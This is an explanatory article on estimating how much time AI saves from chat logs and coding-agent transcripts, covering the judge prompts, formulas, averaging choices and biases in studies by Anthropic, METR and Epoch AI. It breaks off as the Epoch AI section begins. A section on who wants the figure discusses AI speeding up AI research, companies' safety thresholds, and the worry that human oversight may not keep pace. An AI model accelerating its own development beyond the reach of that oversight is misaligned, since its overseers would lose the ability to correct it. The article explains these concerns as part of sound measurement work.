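# Estimating the time AI saves from usage logs and task samples

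## What is being estimated, and why

Researchers use log-based estimation to work out how much time people save by using AI. They start with usage logs, the records that AI tools keep of the work people do with them. A record may be a chat conversation, the transcript of a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code on a person's instructions), or a code change that a software project has accepted. For each piece of work, researchers estimate how long a person would have needed without AI and compare that with the time the person spent. They can then add up the savings for a team, a company or a whole economy.

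Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out the method in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Its researchers applied it to 100,000 chats with Claude and estimated an average saving of about 80% per task. A few months later METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applied the method to coding-agent transcripts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, then adapted it to the accepted code changes of a public software project.

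### Why the time without AI needs estimating

Suppose a log shows that an engineer asked for a data-cleaning script at 10:05, corrected it twice and moved on at 10:40. The log doesn't show how long the script would have taken to write by hand, because nobody wrote it that way. That time is a counterfactual, so we can only estimate it.

Anthropic, METR and Epoch AI all give this job to an LLM judge, a language model that reads the log and answers with a number of hours. Epoch AI instructs its judges to estimate how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce exactly the same code, working alone with an ordinary editor, a compiler, documentation and a web browser. It also tells them to ignore how long the change really took and how long it would take with AI help.

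Experiments measure the counterfactual more directly. Researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the average times. Where such a trial is feasible, it is better evidence than a judge's guess. But the trials so far cover a narrow range of work, and they are getting harder to run. METR turned to transcripts partly because asking people to work without AI costs more as AI becomes more useful. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, developers eventually preferred working with AI so strongly that METR could not run a randomised trial it wanted to run. Logs come from ordinary use, so collecting them doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

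### Bottom-up and top-down

An estimate from logs is bottom-up, meaning it starts from single tasks and builds towards a total. Top-down measurement starts from the total, such as a country's output per hour worked or the rate at which a company's AI models improve. Researchers then try to work out how much of any change in that total was caused by AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent top-down example. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed employee surveys and data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration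 to AI. This 80% is unrelated to the 80% of time saved in the chat study. It is a judgment about causes, which goes beyond measuring the change in pace. Every top-down measure needs such a judgment, because a company's progress might also quicken if it hired more people or bought more chips.

A bottom-up estimate can attribute time savings to AI more easily, because every hour it counts comes from a task that somebody did with AI. Estimating the effect on total output is harder, because it also requires working out what share of all work those tasks make up and what they were worth.

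So far the two approaches do not obviously agree. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) observe that workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive with AI, while growth in GDP and in total factor productivity (output growth not explained by extra labour and capital) remains modest. They suspect part of the gap comes from large time savings on tasks of little value.

Some measures fall in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that the overall pace of progress will probably not keep up with those counts. A follow-up with the same title (November 2026) sorts such measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include the use of coding agents, and outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and an index of model capabilities. Of these, only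 the index measures progress in the top-down sense.

### The basic quantities

Unassisted time is the estimated time a competent person would need to produce the same output without AI. Anthropic's judge bases its estimate on a professional who already has the skills, background information and tools for the task, even if the actual user was a beginner who could not have finished it alone.

Assisted time is the time a person spends working on the task with AI. The machine's running time does not count. If an engineer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and reading its results, and the agent runs for three hours in between while the engineer does something else, the assisted time is ten minutes.

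Two formulas connect them:

- time savings factor = unassisted time ÷ assisted time
- share of time saved = 1 − (assisted time ÷ unassisted time) = 1 − (1 ÷ time savings factor)

| Share of time saved | Time savings factor | Minutes left of each unassisted hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1x | 60 |
| 50% | 2x | 30 |
| 75% | 4x | 15 |
| 80% | 5x | 12 |
| 90% | 10x | 6 |
| 95% | 20x | 3 |

A factor below 1 means that AI slowed the person down.

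When Anthropic writes that Claude speeds up tasks "by about 80%", it means that tasks take about 80% less time, so they are done about five times as fast. A reader who took the phrase to mean "1.8 times as fast" would underestimate the speedup by almost a factor of three.

The table also shows that the factor becomes very sensitive to small errors in the assisted time at the high end. If a task would take one hour unassisted and the log shows six minutes of work, the factor is 10. If the person spent another six minutes that the log missed, the factor drops to 5, although the share of time saved only falls from 90% to 80%. Very large factors therefore deserve more suspicion than moderate ones.

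The estimated speedup across several tasks depends on how it is averaged. Suppose AI cuts one task from ten hours to five (a factor of 2) and another from one hour to three minutes (a factor of 20). The average of the two factors is 11. But total time falls from eleven hours to five hours and three minutes, so the ratio of the totals is only about 2.2. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends the ratio of totals because that is what a manager means by "we saved 30% of the hours". METR's transcript study also uses totals, summing each person's hours for a day.

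Lijo argues that time saved should be measured by comparing two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until somebody uses the result. A log usually stops earlier, at the last message or the accepted code change.

### Four quantities that people confuse

People use "productivity gain" and "uplift" to mean at least four different things, and a figure that is correct for one can be badly wrong for another.

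The time savings factor measures savings on individual tasks and covers only work that somebody did with AI. Workforce speedup is the factor by which AI raises the output of a whole group of workers, including their work without AI. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where AI changes nothing. In those 8 hours, the researcher does work that would take 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 2.5. In a workforce, colleagues who hardly use AI lower the speedup further.

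Both of those measure speed, whereas uplift in value measures what the work is worth. It allows for people changing their task mix, the set of tasks they do and the time they give to each, once AI makes some tasks faster. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the time saving is large, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project. METR's note on task substitution defines uplift in value as the factor by which value with AI, after the task mix has changed, exceeds value before AI. In Cunningham and Whitfill's notation it is u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀), where x₀ is the set of tasks a person would choose without AI, x₁ is the set they choose with it, and u is the value of what they get done.

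That ratio makes sense where value has a natural unit, such as profit or the number of papers produced. Where it has none, Cunningham and Whitfill use time instead, comparing the hours needed to reach the same level of value at the old speeds and at the new ones. This differs from a time savings factor. A judge reading a log estimates how long the same work would have taken without AI, whereas uplift in value depends on how long equally valuable work would have taken, and without AI a sensible person would often have chosen different work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. These are self-reports, and METR doubts their size, but the gap between speed and value is in the expected direction.

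Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of research progress. In AI research, progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so a laboratory whose staff work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same number of chips to finish their experiments. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had stated in April that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa considers these claims consistent because researchers' productivity and overall progress are different measures. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic (2026) reworded that definition in April because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity.

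Even for labour alone, "four times as productive" has several readings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates three that matter here:

- AI is as useful as having all staff work four times as fast at everything, meetings and thinking included.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

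A log-based estimate comes closest to the last of these, but only for the work the logs cover. The first is a much stronger claim. Anthropic published a figure of 4x for its Mythos Preview model, based on a staff survey, but did not make clear which reading it intended. A Redwood Research author estimated the true value on the first reading at about 1.55x, with low confidence.

### Who wants the figure

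Economists want estimates of the time AI saves so they can forecast productivity. How much AI adds to growth depends on how much time it saves, on which tasks, and on how large a part of the economy those tasks are. Anthropic offers its method because official statistics are too coarse to show this and laboratory studies cover too few kinds of work. Its researchers then used their estimates of time saved on individual tasks to estimate the effect on US labour productivity.

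AI developers, and the outside groups that evaluate them, have a more urgent use for these estimates. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, capabilities could arrive faster than anyone has planned for. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that this could bring both the benefits and the destructive uses of AI sooner, and that human oversight of the research might not keep pace. They add that most of the existing data comes from benchmarks, and that nobody knows how directly benchmark scores translate into productivity at work. They want companies and third parties, with government support, to track a range of measures, including how researchers spend their time.

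Safety decisions already depend on such figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and reads METR's November assessment as evidence that Anthropic has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

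Forecasters also rely on the number. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributing forecasters expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecasts because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. Before that estimate, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

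Most of these judgments rest on top-down measures or surveys. Logs are an attractive additional source because developers already have them for their own staff and they show which tasks the savings come from. METR ends its transcript study by urging AI developers to run the same analysis on their internal transcripts and publish the speedup they find.

### An example week

A worked example makes it easier to follow the estimate from the log to a final figure. All its numbers are invented.

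A research engineer at an AI company works 40 hours in a week. The usage logs show 10 of those hours as work with AI and don't record the other 30. An LLM judge reads the logs and estimates that the output would have taken 50 hours without AI.

The time savings factor is 50 ÷ 10 = 5, and the share of time saved is 1 − 10 ÷ 50 = 80%. By this calculation, the engineer saved 40 hours, a full working week. The arithmetic is right. Unassisted time is how long the work would have taken without AI, which can be longer than the week in which it was done. Later sections correct this figure one step at a time.

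## Estimating time saved from chat conversations

Chats are the simplest logs to estimate from because the transcript holds everything that one person and one model wrote. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory sampled chats, had Claude estimate how long the work in each would take with and without AI, and grouped the estimates by type of work.

The time estimates were meant to fill a gap in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier reports counted which tasks people brought to Claude but did not measure how big those tasks were. In one day, a developer might use Claude for nine small documentation edits and one critical infrastructure change. Counting tasks gives all ten equal weight, whereas estimating their hours would show that the infrastructure change was far bigger than the rest.

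### The sample

The 100,000 conversations came from users on the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. These plans mostly serve individuals, many of whom use Claude for their jobs, but the sample contains no traffic from companies that have built Claude into their own software.

To protect privacy, an automated system ran Claude over the transcripts and gave the researchers only figures for groups of conversations. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) include only groups with at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts. In a sample of 100,000, a task that comes up once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times, so it would be left out. The privacy rules also make odd results hard to investigate. If the judge estimates 300 hours for one chat, the researchers can't read that chat to find out why unless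 the user has agreed to share it.

### The two prompts

The judge in this study is Claude itself, working from a separate prompt for each of the two estimates.

The judge estimates unassisted time as the hours that a skilled professional who already has the context and tools would spend on "the tasks done by the Assistant" (Claude). It writes two to five sentences of reasoning and then a number of hours, with decimals for short tasks.

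For assisted time, the judge estimates how many minutes the user spent. Anthropic tells it to consider:

- how many messages the user wrote, and how complex they were
- time reading Claude's responses
- time thinking and formulating questions
- time reviewing the output and asking for changes
- realistic typing and reading speeds
- time carrying out suggestions or running code outside the conversation, if directly relevant to the task

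The judge can make a fair guess at most of these from the text. A 60-word message takes a minute or two to type, and a 500-word answer takes about two minutes to read. The prompt doesn't include message timestamps, so the judge has to estimate the time from the length and content of the exchange.

The judge has much less information about work done outside the conversation. Suppose somebody asks for a cover letter, receives a draft and never writes back. They may have sent the letter straight away, spent an hour rewriting it, or thrown it away, and the transcript would be the same in all three cases. The judge can only add a typical allowance for this work. Anthropic names this unseen time as a main limitation of the study and thinks the estimated savings may be somewhat too high as a result.

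The phrase "done by the Assistant" also affects the result, because it ties unassisted time to what Claude produced rather than what the user needed. If the user wanted one figure and Claude wrote a three-page briefing around it, the judge estimates how long the briefing would take to write. Claude can write long answers in seconds, so a wordier model could raise the estimate without saving anyone more time.

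### From conversations to tasks and dollars

Claude also matches each conversation to an O*NET task, an entry in the US government's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. One such task is modifying software to correct errors. Anthropic then takes the median time estimate across the conversations matched to each task.

Anthropic uses medians because Claude, the judge, sometimes gives extreme estimates. It estimated that some programming tasks would take a person years, and valued some at millions of dollars. If 100 chats match one task, and the judge estimates one hour for 99 of them and 5,000 hours for the last, the mean is about 51 hours but the median is one hour. For averages across many tasks, Anthropic weights each task's median by its number of conversations.

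To turn hours into a cost, the researchers multiply a task's median unassisted time by the average hourly wage in the matching occupation. The wages come from the US government's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics for May 2024. Developing a curriculum, for example, has a median time of 4.5 hours and a cost of $115, or about $26 an hour.

This cost is what a professional would earn for doing the work, regardless of who the user was. For example, a parent's lesson planning at home is valued at a teacher's wage. The cost isn't necessarily money saved, since the parent would not have hired a teacher.

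### What the study found

By these estimates, the average task would take a professional about 1.4 hours without AI and cost $55 in wages. If Claude saves 80% of that time, the user still spends about 17 minutes on it.

Task length varies a lot by occupation. Anthropic estimates an average of 2.0 hours for management tasks, such as selecting investments, and 1.8 hours for legal tasks. Tasks in food preparation, maintenance and transport average 0.3 to 0.5 hours. Costs vary even more, because the longest tasks tend to be in the best-paid occupations (hourly wage and task length have a correlation of 0.8 across the main occupational groups). The average task costs $133 in management, $82 in computing and mathematics, and $8 in food preparation.

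These averages cover only the part of each job that people bring to a chatbot. Food preparation here means tasks like planning and pricing a menu, so we can learn little from the figures about a cook's working day.

The share of time saved also varies by task. The table converts some of Anthropic's percentages into time savings factors.

| Task | Share of time saved | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
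| Developing a curriculum | 96% | about 25x |
| Compiling information from reports | about 95% | about 20x |
| Writing invoices, memos and similar documents | 87% | 7.7x |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5x |
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25x |

For most tasks, the estimated time saving is between 50% and 95%, with a peak between 80% and 90%. Compiling reports is near the top because Claude can read and extract information much faster than a person can. Anthropic suggests that the saving for checking diagnostic images is so low because experts already do it quickly. Using a chatbot always takes a few minutes, since the user has to write a request and read the reply. If a radiologist needs five minutes alone and four with Claude, the saving is 20%, however good the answer is.

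In the most extreme example that Anthropic gives, curriculum work that would take 4.5 hours without AI took users 11 minutes. This figure is very sensitive to work outside the chat. If teachers typically spent another 30 minutes adapting the material to their own classes, and the judge's estimate left that out, the true assisted time would be 41 minutes and the factor would fall from about 25 to 6.6.

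### Why the figures are 80%, 81% and 84%

Anthropic reports that the median time saving with Claude was 84% across conversations and 81% across O*NET tasks. Its headline figure for the typical saving is 80%.

The first two differ because they count different things. An invented sample of nine conversations shows how:

| Task | Conversations | Time saved in each |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | 5 | 85% |
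| Drafting memos | 2 | 80% |
| Troubleshooting hardware | 2 | 50% |

The median time saved across the nine conversations is 85%, from a conversation about code. Across the three tasks, the median is 80%, for memos. The mean over all nine conversations is lower still, at 76%, because the hardware chats pull it down.

In the real data, a few tasks account for many of the conversations. Appel and colleagues found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in a sample from November 2025, and that fixing software bugs alone made up 6%. The median across conversations gives such tasks a lot of weight, whereas the median across O*NET tasks counts bug-fixing once, the same as a task with 15 conversations. The conversation median is higher (84%, compared with 81% for the task median), which suggests that the most common tasks have slightly larger savings than the rest.

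Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the 80%. It may be the 81% rounded down, or an average of task medians weighted by conversations, which is how the researchers averaged hours and costs. An 80% saving corresponds to a time savings factor of 5x, and 84% corresponds to 6.25x.

All three describe a typical chat or task. A long task counts for no more than a short one, so none of the three is a ratio of total hours.

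### Who the imagined professional is

The judge compares the user with a competent professional, even though the user may be very different from one. Suppose a professional would need one hour to write a spreadsheet macro and a beginner would need six. If the beginner finishes it with Claude in 20 minutes, the judge should report a factor of 3, although the beginner worked 18 times as fast as they would have alone.

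Some users could not have done the work themselves. In the sample that Appel and colleagues studied, the judge rated the user as able to complete the task without Claude in 88% of conversations. The share was 96% for help with everyday personal tasks and 82% for software development. Without Claude, users in the remaining conversations might have paid somebody, asked a friend or given up. Claude may have been very useful to them, but it is misleading to count the professional's unassisted time as time that they saved.

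Appel and colleagues classified 46% of conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. The 2025 study drew its sample in the same season, so its split was probably similar. It did not separate these categories, so it applied a professional's wage to student essays and holiday plans as well as to paid work. Studies of productivity at work would do better to analyze work chats separately, because they may involve longer tasks or different savings.

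The assumption that the professional already has all the context could instead make the savings look too small, as Anthropic acknowledges. A lawyer who takes over a contract first has to learn what the client wants, and someone has to explain it. The judge leaves that time out of the unassisted estimate but counts the time the user spends explaining the same things to Claude. Anthropic adds that the savings could look too large if Claude's work is worse than a professional's, because the two times would then be for work of different quality.

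### What counts as one task

Anthropic treats each conversation as one unit, but people don't always finish a piece of work in one conversation. Someone might ask for a report in one chat, dislike the result, start again in a second chat and polish the new draft in a third. If the judge estimates three hours for each draft and one hour for the polishing, the estimates add up to seven hours of unassisted work. Without AI, the person would have written the report once, in perhaps four hours.

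Suppose the same thing happens in the example week, and 5 of the 50 unassisted hours are for a script the engineer had already requested in an earlier conversation and then started again from scratch. Without AI, the engineer would have written the script only once, so unassisted time falls to 45 hours. Assisted time stays at 10 hours because the engineer spent time on both attempts. The time savings factor drops from 5 to 4.5, and the hours saved drop from 40 to 35.

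A percentage averaged over chats can hide this problem. If each of the three report chats shows a saving of 80%, their average will too, even if the saving on the whole report was much smaller. Anthropic recognises that further work on the same product in later sessions would lower the savings. To correct for this, the researchers would have to link the conversations that belong to one piece of work, but the study analyses each conversation on its own.

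One conversation can also contain several tasks, as Appel and colleagues found in 9% of chats. The judge's estimate covers the whole conversation, but the conversation is assigned to a single O*NET entry, so the time estimated for that entry may include unrelated work.

The O*NET entries are broad. Debugging can mean repairing one line or reorganising a whole codebase. A median for debugging therefore depends on the mix of small and large jobs people brought to Claude that week, and it can change when the mix changes, even if every job takes as long as before.

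### How later reports changed the measurement

Anthropic has since made the time estimates a regular part of the Economic Index. For the report published in January 2026, Appel and colleagues used slightly modified versions of the two prompts on much larger samples of one million Claude.ai conversations and one million records from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Both samples cover 13 to 20 November 2025.

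| Sample | Average unassisted time | Average assisted time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, 2025 study | 1.4 hours | about 17 minutes (implied by the 80%) | 5x |
| Claude.ai, January 2026 report | 3.1 hours | 15.4 minutes | 12x |
| API, January 2026 report | 1.7 hours | 5 minutes | 20x |

Between the first two rows, assisted time hardly changed but unassisted time more than doubled, probably in large part because the two reports use different averages. The rows are therefore not good evidence that Claude's savings more than doubled within weeks. The 1.4 hours is an average of task medians, which keeps extreme estimates out, while the 3.1 hours is an average over all conversations. A few very long estimates, accurate or not, can account for most of a mean. For example, if four requests would take 0.5, 1, 1 and 10 hours, their median is 1 hour and their mean is just over 3.

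Appel and colleagues also report average factors by task difficulty, which they measure as the years of schooling needed to understand the user's messages. On Claude.ai, the factor is about 9 for tasks at 12 years of schooling and about 12 for tasks at 16 years. Claude therefore appears to save more time on harder tasks, although it also fails at them somewhat more often.

The differences come mostly from the estimate of unassisted time. Software development averages 3.3 hours without AI and 15.8 minutes with it, while managing everyday personal matters averages 1.8 hours without AI and 14.7 minutes with it. People may really spend about a quarter of an hour on a chat whatever the subject, or a transcript may give the judge so little evidence about the user's time that its estimates stay close to a typical value.

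The API figures are harder to interpret. Each record is a single request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, and many requests come from automated programs. The judge still has to estimate how many minutes a user spent, even if nobody was watching. A factor of 20 here may be so high partly because the record includes little of the surrounding human work.

In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) repeated the measurement on a million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February. Average unassisted time had fallen by about 2 minutes, or roughly 1%, to about 3.1 hours. This is the most recent average in the main text of the Economic Index reports.

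Even this small fall probably has more to do with the users than with the model. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations as more casual users signed up, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on holiday. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Anthropic counts much of the work people do with its coding agent, Claude Code. If people move their long tasks to another product, average task length on Claude.ai will fall even if no individual task gets shorter.

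Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations continuously for its June report, whereas each earlier report relied on seven days of data. The sampling period can affect the results because personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. The June report also combines chats with sessions in Cowork, a product in which Claude can carry out longer tasks on its own. Its main chapters give no new average for how long tasks take with or without AI. Anthropic last updated the Economic Index page on 26 June 2026.

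The June report adds a classification of what each conversation produced, which reveals a problem with the unassisted-time prompt. The most common output is an explanation, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. It is fairly clear what it would mean for a professional to write the same report, but a professional with the necessary knowledge wouldn't need an explanation. The judge can estimate how long an expert would take to write the explanation out. Without AI, though, the user would probably have searched the web or read a textbook.

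### What a sample of chats leaves out

The 2025 sample covers only tasks that people chose to bring to one company's chat product. People usually don't start a conversation about a task if they expect Claude to be useless for it, so the average time saved in the sample doesn't apply to the rest of their work.

It also leaves out people's work with agents, which has since grown quickly. Anthropic writes in the June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Logs can look very different even when the output is the same. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human message.

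The mix of tasks also differs between products. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. An estimate of the average time scientists save would therefore depend on which product's logs it used, and neither product's mix of tasks matches how scientists divide their time.

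Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that public collections of chats lean towards casual conversation. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use, but the company still collected the data.

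The assisted-time prompt also assumes that people read what the model writes. This is reasonable for a chat, where the answer is usually what the user wanted, but less so for agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. A judge could therefore greatly overestimate assisted time by assuming that people read all of this output, though it would miss the work of supervising agents if it allowed no time for reading.

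## Estimating time saved from coding-agent transcripts and merged code

A coding agent may work for an hour after a single instruction, so the length of its transcript is a poor measure of how long a person worked. Its user may also be running several agents at once. Some sessions fail, and nobody keeps what they produced.

Amy Deng of METR adapted the chat method to deal with these problems in a study published in February 2026. The study uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. Deng left out transcripts containing confidential information and calculated a time savings factor for each person on each day. A factor for each session would be harder to interpret, because people with several sessions open divide their attention between them.

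### Judging a long transcript

The estimate of unassisted time uses two models. GPT-4o first shortens the transcript by summarising each of the agent's turns in two parts, what the agent did and what resulted. A summary might record that the agent explored the codebase and drafted a plan, without listing every file it opened. The shortened transcript keeps the code changes in full. GPT-5 then reads it and estimates how many minutes an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the "net successful output".

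That phrase makes the estimate stricter than Anthropic's, which covers everything Claude did in the chat. Deng's prompt and rules tell the judge to leave out:

- work that the user rejected
- work that the user abandoned, for example by asking for one feature and then switching to another
- setting up and managing agents, which nobody would do without AI
- explanations of code that the agent wrote in the same session
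- repairs to trivial bugs that the agent introduced and an experienced engineer would have avoided
- the writing of long design documents, as opposed to the thinking needed to reach the design

Suppose a user asks for a login page, sees the plan, drops the idea and asks for an export button instead. The agent builds the button, then finds and fixes a bug in its own code. The judge should count only the time it would take to plan and build the button by hand.

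To apply these rules, the judge has to classify which requests succeeded. It counts thanks or a move to the next topic as success, and "try again" as failure. Sessions where the user leaves without comment are harder to classify. The prompt includes an example in which the agent fails, the user leaves and the correct estimate is zero, but Deng found that the judge still tends to count a request as successful when the user quits without complaining.

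### Counting assisted time in ten-minute windows

Transcripts have timestamps, so Deng could measure assisted time from them instead of relying on a model's estimate. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts every window in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. A window counts once even if the person typed to several agents in it.

Here is an invented example in which an engineer runs two sessions side by side:

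| Window | Session A | Session B | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:10 | message | message | 10 |
| 10:10–10:20 | message | none | 10 |
| 10:20–10:30 | none | none | 0 |
| 10:30–10:40 | none | message | 10 |
| 10:40–10:50 | message | message | 10 |

Assisted time is 40 minutes. If the judge estimates 90 minutes of unassisted time for session A and 70 for session B, the factor is 160 ÷ 40 = 4. Each session has messages in three windows, so adding the sessions separately would count the overlapping minutes twice, giving 60 minutes of assisted time and a factor of only 2.7.

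To study single transcripts, Deng splits each shared window equally between the sessions active in it. Session A then gets 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 minutes and a factor of 4.5. Session B also gets 20 minutes and a factor of 3.5.

The count can overstate the engineer's time, because typing "yes" takes a second but adds ten minutes, or understate it, because reading an agent's plan for ten minutes without typing adds nothing. If the engineer spent the empty window from 10:20 to 10:30 reading, the true assisted time was 50 minutes and the factor was 3.2.

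These errors are largest in sessions with few messages. Deng's highest factor for a single transcript was 196x. The user had asked an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which the judge estimated would take 785 minutes unassisted. A factor of 196x implies about four minutes of assisted time. This is less than one window, so the user must have been typing in other sessions at the same time. Reading the evaluation properly would probably have taken more than four minutes by itself.

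The method also depends on knowing which messages a person typed. METR's *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, code released so that other organisations can repeat the analysis, warns that Claude Code files many automatic messages under the user's name and records some real user decisions, such as refusing a proposed action, elsewhere. People can also have one agent write the instructions for another. Deng checked 100 supposedly human messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes.

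*From Experiments to Decisions* (2026), a paper on autonomous coding research, estimates some of the missing reading time. For each of 483 human inputs to coding agents, it models how long the person spent reading the agent's last response, based on the response's length, the fraction a person would probably read and a reading speed. It caps the estimate, takes account of how long the response had been on screen, and counts overlapping stretches of activity only once. This is more realistic than a flat ten minutes, but the reading speed and the fraction read are assumptions, and the logs still miss much of the thinking and preparation that people do elsewhere.

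Suppose that, in the example week, the engineer spent 2 of the 30 unrecorded hours following the agents' progress and reading their plans without typing anything. Assisted time would then rise from 10 hours to 12. Unassisted time, corrected for the repeated script, would stay at 45 hours, so the time savings factor would fall from 4.5 to 3.75 and the hours saved from 35 to 33.

### What METR found

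Deng estimates that Claude Code made the seven staff about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. The best estimates for individuals run from 2.1 to 11.6 times as fast, and the wider range includes the uncertainty from day-to-day variation, which Deng measured by repeatedly resampling each person's days.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average main agents running at once | Hours using Claude Code per active day | Active days |
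|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.62 | 2.32 | 11.32 | 26 |
| B | 6.34 | 1.52 | 4.05 | 19 |
| C | 5.08 | 1.40 | 3.87 | 18 |
| D | 3.90 | 1.17 | 1.98 | 11 |
| E | 3.33 | 1.19 | 2.99 | 20 |
| F | 3.15 | 1.26 | 3.19 | 20 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 11 |

A main agent is one the person deals with directly. The averages cover only the time when at least one session was active, so G's average of 1.05 means G almost never had two sessions active at once.

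People who ran more agents in parallel tended to have higher factors, but the evidence for a causal link is weak. The sample has only seven people, and A is far from the rest on every measure. Among D, E and F, F ran the most agents but had the lowest factor. People who run many agents may also be the most skilled with them, or may have work that is easy to divide. Deng doesn't claim to have shown causation but believes that working in parallel may raise the factor substantially.

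If one engineer supervises two agents within the same ten-minute windows, unassisted time can double while assisted time stays the same. Staff member A arranges the working day around running agents in parallel. A writes detailed plans with instructions for checking the result, which sometimes lets an agent run alone for one to three hours while A starts other sessions. A often has more than ten terminal sessions open.

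The result for A is also the hardest to believe. If the 11.32 hours a day are the same hours that METR used as assisted time, a factor of 11.62 implies about 130 hours of unassisted work on a typical active day, which is more than three ordinary working weeks. Deng checked whether a few extreme transcripts might explain the result. The mean and median factors across A's transcripts were fairly close, so outliers probably aren't responsible. This check would not detect an error that affected most of the transcripts.

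*ParallelPilot* (2026), an interview study with a tool for supervising parallel agents, reports a similar way of working. Developers typically open another session when they would otherwise be waiting for the first agent to finish, then stay busy monitoring, answering questions and redirecting the agents. Parallel work therefore turns idle time into working time, but a count of typed messages misses the time spent watching.

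Agents can also launch sub-agents to handle parts of a task. These could raise the factor with little or no extra attention from the user. But the number of sub-agents is a poor measure of how much work happens at once. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) measured the share of each run in which at least two sub-agents were active. The median was more than half in Claude Code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started delegating earlier and created sub-agents often, but in many of its runs no two were ever active at once.

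### Why METR's factor is a soft upper bound

Deng describes each person's factor as a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made them, and believes the true gain is substantially lower. This is partly because people use agents for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, and spend much of the day on work where agents don't help. Deng also thinks the factor probably overstates the time saved on the logged tasks themselves.

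The judge's time estimates were longer than most of the 34 human estimates Deng checked them against. One likely cause is that the judge estimates times for a generic experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish it faster. Like Anthropic's judge, it reads each log in isolation, so it can count restarted work twice or credit work that somebody later undoes. It excludes obvious agent management but can't always detect smaller overheads, such as splitting a job into steps that a person would have skipped.

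For a few days, several staff also estimated how much faster Claude Code had made them on that day's tasks. All their estimates were lower than the speedup factors calculated from their transcripts.

The bound is approximate because some errors could make it too low. If a person saves even more time on AI-assisted work outside Claude Code, such as writing in a chat window, their overall gain could exceed the factor for coding, though Deng considers this unlikely for the seven staff. The ten-minute windows can also overestimate the time spent on short messages, which would make the factor too low.

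### Epoch AI's study of merged code

Few outsiders can read a company's transcripts, so Epoch AI adapted METR's method to code that anyone can read, in the public repository where OpenAI develops Codex. The unit of analysis is the pull request, a proposed code change that becomes part of the project once somebody merges it.

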